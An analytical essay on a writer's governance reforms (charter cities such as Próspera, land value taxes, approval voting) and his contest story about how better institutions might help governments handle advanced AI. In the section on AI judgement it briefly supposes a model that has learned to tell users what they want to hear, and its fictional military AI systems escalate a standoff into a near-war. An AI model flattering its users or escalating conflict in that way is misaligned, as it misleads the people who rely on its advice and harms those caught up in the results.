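A commenter on the finished script argued that charter cities would help rich people avoid paying for the public goods that had made them rich. People would build their wealth on a country's schools, hospitals and research, then move to a low-tax city. Cities competing for them would cut taxes and pollution rules further, and the commenter thought they might end up like the old company towns.

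Wagner agreed that many such places are useless tax havens, with Monaco and the Cayman Islands as possible examples. But he argued that Dubai, South Korea and Guangzhou had set out to create broad, lasting growth and succeeded, and that charter city advocates had these models in mind. Nearly 200 countries already have to agree on pollution and other shared problems, and he thought a few more cities, which would lack full sovereignty anyway, should not make this much harder, though he still regarded the added difficulty as a real trade-off.

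Another commenter replied that low taxes are built into the charter city model. Good institutions depend on people, culture and stability, the commenter argued, and a new settlement in a badly governed country has none of these, so a low tax rate is one of the few things it can credibly promise. In the commenter's view, foreigners founded Próspera on empty land to suit themselves, unlike Dubai, Singapore and the Chinese zones. The commenter pointed to Próspera's low, regressive taxes and to the company appointees who can veto elected members' decisions. Even at Itana, which Nigerians run for Nigeria's benefit, tax exemptions seemed to the commenter to be the real attraction.

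This is a better argument than the first objection because it explains why good intentions might not be enough. It does not show that every charter city must turn out this way. A host government could insist on ordinary tax rates, for example, though it would find fewer investors.

The script calls Próspera "currently operating" but does not mention that Honduras had already repealed the zones' legal framework in 2022, under the left-wing president Xiomara Castro. Since the script, the Supreme Court has also declared the law behind the zones unconstitutional, in September 2024, as Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024) reports. (ZEDE is the Spanish abbreviation for the zones.) Próspera ZEDE, the zone's administration, maintains that it keeps all its original powers because the constitution and investment treaties protect rights that investors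 had already acquired. Próspera says it had 250 registered companies by December 2024, but this gives little idea of how many people live or work there.

The conservative president Nasry Asfura took office in January 2026 and has been friendlier. Pineda (2026), in a hostile editorial titled *Próspera*, reports that the economic development secretary signed an agreement on 17 July recognising Próspera as an intermediary for foreign investors. Pineda asks why the government is lending legitimacy to an unconstitutional zone, and objects that Próspera plans to promote projects on Garífuna land without consulting the Garífuna people. In September, however, the attorney general's office filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, and Próspera responded by asking for talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).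 Two days later, Cruz (2026), in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, described the zones as still "legally void".

Próspera's parent company is also seeking compensation from Honduras at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), an arbitration body at the World Bank. Castro's government withdrew from ICSID in 2024, and Asfura's government rejoined it. ICSID (2026) dates the ratification to 17 July, the day of the agreement with Próspera. The case continued in the meantime. In early 2025, the tribunal ruled that the investors did not have to go through the Honduran courts first, and in March 2026 it refused to hear Honduras's objections separately from the rest of the case. Neither ruling decides whether Honduras owes anything.

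The commenter who criticised Próspera said it was demanding roughly the government's whole annual budget, at a time when its claim was about $10.7 billion. *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (Mealey's, 2026) puts the claim at $1.6 billion, although *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (IISD, 2026) gave $10.8 billion in the same month. If the lower figure is right, the comparison is out of date, but the claim is still very large for a poor country.

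The dispute shows a problem with Wagner's case for small trials. A trial carries little risk only if the people running it can stop it when it goes badly, but investors want a promise that the rules will last. Próspera says that Honduras guaranteed its rules for fifty years. Hondurans elected a government that wanted to stop the project, and the country has been in arbitration ever since.

### Taxing land but not buildings

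In a forum comment, Wagner says he would also like to see charter cities in rich countries, including a large American city that "used a Georgist land tax instead of an income tax", but he calls this too niche for the video. The script does mention Telosa, a proposed American city that would pay for services by taxing land.

Suppose a plot would earn 10,000 a year as bare land, and the building on it earns another 20,000. A 20% tax on the total raises 6,000, and so does a 60% tax on the land's share. If the owner adds a floor that earns 10,000 more, the tax on the total rises to 8,000, but the land tax stays at 6,000, so it doesn't discourage building. It also doesn't reduce the supply of land, which is fixed. An owner who leaves the plot empty still owes 6,000, which is a reason to build or sell.

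The tax also lowers the price of land. At a discount rate of 5%, land that earns 10,000 a year is worth 200,000. After the tax it earns 4,000 and is worth 80,000. A later buyer loses nothing, because the lower price makes up for the tax. The whole loss of 120,000 falls on whoever owned the land when the government announced the tax.

That loss is the main political obstacle. Georgists reply that the community created most of the land's value, but this doesn't compensate someone who paid the full price last year. A government could reduce the loss by phasing the tax in or cutting other taxes. Under Wagner's swap, a worker with a modest house might gain, while a pensioner with a valuable house and little income would lose. A new city avoids most of the problem by taxing land before anyone has paid the untaxed price.

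Valuing the land is a more technical difficulty, because land in a city rarely sells without a building on it. An assessor has to estimate how much of the 30,000 comes from the land. An estimate of 15,000 instead of 10,000 raises the tax from 6,000 to 9,000. Sales of empty plots and of buildings the buyer intends to demolish provide some guidance. Errors matter more as the rate rises, and a tax that replaced a city's income tax would probably need a high rate.

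Pittsburgh is the best-known American test of a land value tax. In 1979 and 1980, the city raised its tax rate on land to more than five times the rate on buildings, and construction then boomed while it declined in most comparable cities. The economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab attributed the boom mainly to a shortage of office space, but thought the land tax had helped by letting the city raise money without taxing new buildings more heavily. Pittsburgh dropped the system in 2001 after a revaluation of property angered homeowners.

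Denmark's 2007 reorganisation of local government changed land tax rates by different amounts in different places. The economists Høj, Jørgensen and Schou found that house prices moved by about the full long-run value of the tax change, as in the example above. This supports the theory that the tax falls on existing owners, and confirms that they have good reason to oppose it.

### Approving more than one candidate

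Wagner writes even less about approval voting. In one forum comment, Wagner wishes there were more organisations like the Center for Election Science, the main American group that campaigns for it, but does not explain why approval voting would be better than other methods.

The usual argument for approval voting is that it prevents similar candidates from splitting the vote. Suppose 100 people have one vote each, and A gets 40, B gets 35 and C gets 25. A wins, even if the other 60 voters all prefer both B and C to A. Under approval voting, if all of C's voters also approve B, and 15 of B's voters also approve C, B wins with 60 approvals, while A and C get 40 each.

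In 2018, voters in Fargo, North Dakota, made it the first American city to adopt approval voting. St. Louis followed in 2020, using it to choose two finalists for a second round. Seattle's voters considered it in 2022 but chose ranked ballots instead. In 2025, North Dakota's legislature banned both approval voting and ranked ballots statewide, overriding Fargo's decision. Missouri had banned ranked ballots the year before but made an exception that protected the system in St. Louis.

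Critics object that approving a second choice can defeat a voter's first choice. In the example, C's supporters helped B win. Had they approved only C, B would have had 35, and C would have tied with A on 40. B's supporters can reason the same way, and if both groups approve only their favourite, A wins with 40, as before.

Supporters of approval voting reply that this worst case is no worse than the present system, and that voters never have a reason to withhold approval from their real favourite, whereas they often do when they have only one vote. In the 2021 St. Louis mayoral primary, voters approved an average of about 1.6 of the four candidates, so many evidently approved more than one. It is unclear from the average how many of the others liked only one candidate and how many were protecting a favourite.

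## How better institutions could help make AI safe

The largest benefit Wagner claims for better government is a better chance of surviving advanced AI. He describes how this might happen in "Peace Through Prophecy", his 2022 contest entry with Gurvich and Oatley.

### A contest with a happy ending

The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding competition required entrants to describe a 2045 in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, had existed for at least five years. The United States, the EU and China had to be in an uneasy balance, the world had to have avoided major wars and other global catastrophes, and the future had to look bright. Each team submitted a timeline, two short stories, a piece of art, film or music, and answers to questions such as how the world had avoided an AI arms race. According to the Future of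 Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams took part. "Peace Through Prophecy" won one of two second prizes, worth $10,000 each. Researchers at Cambridge won the other, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022).

The rules guaranteed a good outcome, so the story cannot be evidence that reform leads to one. Wagner acknowledges this, calling it the most realistic story he could tell under unrealistic constraints, one in which humanity "lucks out". AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Wagner thinks the odds might be against solving it in time, even in his cooperative utopia.

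Before the entries came in, Daniel Kokotajlo raised a worry about the format in a comment on the contest announcement. If someone had asked for optimistic stories about Covid-19 in January 2020, he wrote, people would have imagined a milder virus and better vaccines, and policies based on their stories would have failed. He wanted entrants to start from a realistic world and show which actions would improve it. Wagner later admitted in the same thread to "playing on easy mode" in one respect, because his story makes the spread of prediction markets look effortless when it is a long shot that would take a great deal of work. He hoped the story would encourage people to do that work.

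### From local paperwork to the Delhi Accords

The story begins in 2024, when China encourages local governments to automate their administration with AI. Most provinces make mild changes, similar to Estonia's online public services. A few go further and let economic models adjust certain tax rates, use AI research assistants to weigh the costs and benefits of policies, or combine AI with prediction markets. These few prosper, and neighbouring regions and then rival powers copy them, hoping for similar growth.

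In *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner then describes "snowball effects" in which passing one reform makes it easier to pass others. In his example, a new prediction market produces a recommendation to replace the American electoral college with a national popular vote, held by approval voting. The idea is somewhat plausible, because a government that has become better at judging policies should also be better at judging reforms. But the change would still require a constitutional amendment, and the states that benefit from the electoral college would have to agree to lose it. Reform can also provoke a reaction. In Fargo, voters chose a new voting method and their state legislature banned it.

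By 2045, the US Congress debates the weights in an index of life expectancy, social trust, GDP and other measures instead of passing laws directly. Traders bet on how each proposed law would affect the index, and a law forecast to raise it passes automatically if it is easy to understand and respects people's rights. This is close to full futarchy. The EU is more cautious, but it develops open-source tools for government that Brazil and Indonesia adopt.

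AI policy goes much less well. During the 2030s governments nationalise most of the leading laboratories and armed forces rush to adopt AI, while hardly anyone in power pays enough attention to alignment. In 2038, AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending a more aggressive posture. Each side's moves trigger warnings from the other side's systems. For about a day, until their leaders talk, China and the United States each believe the other is invading. Wagner calls this the Flash Crash War, after the sudden 2010 stock market plunge in which automated trading systems also reacted to one another.

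Two years later the superpowers adopt the Delhi Accords. Under the main provisions, they agree to:

- nationalise the top AI laboratories and merge them into a single Alignment Project;
- take over chip factories and supercomputer clusters and ban dangerous research, on the model of controls on uranium and long-range missiles;
- secure nuclear command systems and the technology for synthesising viruses;
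- let companies and individuals use approved AI systems through a controlled interface;
- respect rights, and cap both inequality and the pace of economic growth.

The Accords are provisional. Research teams in the Alignment Project try different methods, attack one another's work and combine several safeguards. They hope to build a superintelligence that is not far above human ability and can help with the next step. The world completes this centralisation only a few years before anyone discovers a truly superhuman design.

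### Plan A and Plan B

Outside the story, Wagner begins with a strategy he considers common on LessWrong and calls "Plan A", in which researchers build an aligned superintelligence first, then use it to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Wagner thinks this is a decent plan, because almost every good future requires solving alignment anyway. But it depends on somebody having a commanding lead, and it would work less well if AI improved gradually and many groups had similar systems.

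Later evidence supports that doubt. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the real lead is longer, but several of the leading companies are close to one another.

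"Plan B" relies on global coordination, usually to buy more time for alignment research. Wagner cites a forum post suggesting that activists might slow AGI research at technology companies in much the way Israel has tried to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Better governance would support this plan, because governments that judge risks well should be more willing to agree on limits. Wagner says that other people, with different strengths, could do this work alongside the technical research.

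Versions of Plan B now have prominent advocates. Nate Soares, whose pessimism about warning shots prompted Wagner's 2022 comments on institutions, argued in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment that the United States, China and other countries should cooperate to stop superintelligent AI. On the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, Thomas Larson and Romeo Dean discussed a scenario in which superintelligence is delayed until 2040. They call it "Plan A", although it is much closer to Wagner's Plan B. Neither proposal requires Congress to adopt futarchy first. Anyone who thinks present governments can reach such an agreement has less reason to fund Wagner's reforms for the sake of AI safety.

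### Too slow for 2030

Wagner conceded in 2022 that governance reform might be very helpful by 2070 but not by 2030. This was already a serious weakness, and AI's progress since has made it worse. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (*"Why would you ruin your career?"*, Live Science, September 2026). Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still need human help, though nobody knows for how long. Google DeepMind reported in October that a human had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, October 2026).

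The reforms have moved much more slowly. No national government uses futarchy, even for minor decisions. If developers broke ground on a charter city tomorrow, by Schukraft and Bernard's timetable no one could fairly assess it until 2046, a year after Wagner's story ends.

The story also gives governments a long gap between AGI and superintelligence. Several commenters on the contest announcement expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, which would leave no time for a treaty like the Delhi Accords. One of the people responsible for the rules replied that a fast jump was not guaranteed, and cited a Metaculus forecast of about a 20% chance that the transition would take more than five years, as the contest assumed.

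Wagner could answer that some of the reforms are quick. A ministry could open an advisory prediction market on an AI bill within weeks, without waiting for a new city or constitution. But this defends only part of the plan, because the story depends on reforms spreading until most of the world governs itself differently.

### Whether AI and prediction markets help each other

AI might speed up the spread of reform. Wagner argues that even weak AI is well suited to government because it makes prediction, planning and administration easier, and that better institutions then help society use AI well.

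The first half of this claim has good support. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI models and people estimate the chances of the same future events. Scores are the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, adjusted for difficulty, so lower is better. Without the adjustment, someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081. The institute's trend line has the models catching up around November 2026, with a margin of error of more than a year. In Metaculus's summer 2025 tournament, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth, ahead of most of the human entrants.

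AI can also improve human forecasts. Schoenegger, Park, Karger and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-Augmented Predictions* that people who consulted a capable AI assistant were about a quarter more accurate than a control group with a weaker one. An assistant instructed to be overconfident also helped, so it is unclear how much the quality of the advice mattered.

An AI system could cheaply estimate the effects of a thousand obscure bills, which would help with dull but important questions that few people bet on. But a government with such a system might use its estimates and skip the market. The market would still be useful if traders used different models and lost money when they were wrong. If most of them used the same two or three models, the price would reflect those models' mistakes while looking like a broad consensus.

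Besides forecasting, the story requires judgement about what matters, since its AI-assisted policy analysts quickly identify alignment as the most pressing problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that leading models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. Wagner's governments would also rely on AI advice about AI before anyone had solved alignment. A model that misjudged the danger, or had learned to tell users what they wanted to hear, would distort a decision that governments must get right for the story to work.

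### Would better forecasts produce an agreement?

Wagner's explanation for the Delhi Accords draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. In the story, AI makes the far future so strange that countries can no longer tell what winning would mean. They agree to terms that protect everyone because they don't know who would come out ahead.

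A hypothetical example shows when this works. Suppose the winner of an AI race gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, while a joint project gives each side 45. A race has a 30% chance of ending in disaster for both. A country with an even chance of winning expects 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35 from racing, so it should sign. If it puts its chance of winning at 80%, it expects 56 and should race. But if the risk of disaster is 50%, even a country that puts its chance of winning at 80% expects only 40 and should sign.

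Credible forecasts could therefore push both sides towards a deal by showing that the risk is high, or push the leader away from one by showing that it is winning. Wagner needs markets that reveal the danger without revealing the likely winner. In a podcast, Larson and Dean discuss China's difficulty in getting the machines that make the most advanced chips, and a widening gap in computing power. If they are right about the gap, the likely winner is becoming clearer.

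Disaster is also the harder of the two to price. One commenter on the contest announcement noted that people who expect AI to transform everything have little reason to bet on it, because their winnings may be worthless afterwards. An organiser replied that forecasters on Metaculus do not stake anything. That is a fair defence of Metaculus, but the problem remains for any system that relies on traders risking money.

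Even an accurate prediction market may not change what governments do. Schechtman notes in *Betting on Reality* that in the hours before the United States struck Iran, a cluster of large anonymous bets correctly predicted when the war would start. The bettors may have known about the plans, and their accuracy did not stop the attack. Governments often fight or compete because they want different things, and sometimes a single government has conflicting aims. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, Sebastian Mallaby argues that American policymakers face such a conflict in trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive. A forecast could help them see what they would give up with each choice, but they would still have to choose, and then find a way to check that China was keeping its side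 of a bargain.

### The work done by the near-war

The reformed governments in the story neglect alignment for most of the 2030s, even though they already get advice from markets and AI analysts. They act only after the Flash Crash War. This is awkward for Wagner, because a frightening war, rather than better institutions, seems to have made them act.

Wagner's best defence is that the reforms determine how governments respond to a scare. He contrasts their strong, well-directed response with the confused reaction to Covid-19, which answers Soares's doubts about warning shots. But the plan then depends on the scare being the right size, because a smaller one might go unnoticed and a larger one could start the war it was supposed to prevent. The Flash Crash War was also not a case of misalignment, as Wagner acknowledges, so the governments had to draw a broader lesson from it than the facts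 required.

Real concern about AI has since spread without a near-war or a new form of government. In a 2026 forum comment, Wagner attributes this to ordinary learning combined with a "preference cascade", in which people speak up because others have made a once-embarrassing view respectable. More coverage and endorsements from prominent people introduce the issue to a wider audience, and some of those people are persuaded and speak up too. Wagner thinks most people are learning about a new issue, while influential people are more likely to be changing their minds or speaking openly for the first time. He uses the cascade to explain why the change was sudden, and to think about who might speak up next and when the trend might slow down.

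Recent events fit this account. In May 2026 Wagner shared a link to Pope Leo XIV's 42,000-word letter on AI, which the Pope presented alongside a co-founder of Anthropic, according to the news story quoted in *New Vatican Encyclical on AI Governance*. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, from September, credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with turning an existing cascade into "an avalanche". But the public worries about more than extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse net rating among voters than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, and lists job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance among people's main worries. Voters with those worries may want job protection more than an international research project on alignment.

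### The agreements of November 2026

Governments have so far responded to this concern with much weaker commitments than the Delhi Accords. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, whereas in the Accords the superpowers end the race between their own laboratories.

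Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His proposal is closer to the Accords in reach, but he has no power to make the United States or China accept it.

Wagner could take this as support for his view that present institutions respond weakly to large dangers. It fits just as well with a simpler explanation, that the two leading powers understand the danger and still prefer to keep their freedom of action. Better forecasting would help if weak institutions are the problem, but it might do little if the two powers already understand the danger.

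Governance competition, which Wagner hopes will spread good reforms, could make joint limits harder to reach. In his story, regions copy whatever brings growth and are then asked to cap growth under the Accords. A government that had spent fifteen years competing for investment would have strong reasons to refuse, or to sign and then allow a data centre that broke the limits. Wagner has argued that a few more charter cities would not make global agreements much harder. That is plausible for pollution, since one small city emits little, but a single place that welcomed banned AI research could undo much of the agreement if it could get enough chips. The Accords' control of chip factories is therefore their most useful defence against holdouts, because only a few countries make the most advanced chips and a city without them has little to offer a rogue laboratory.
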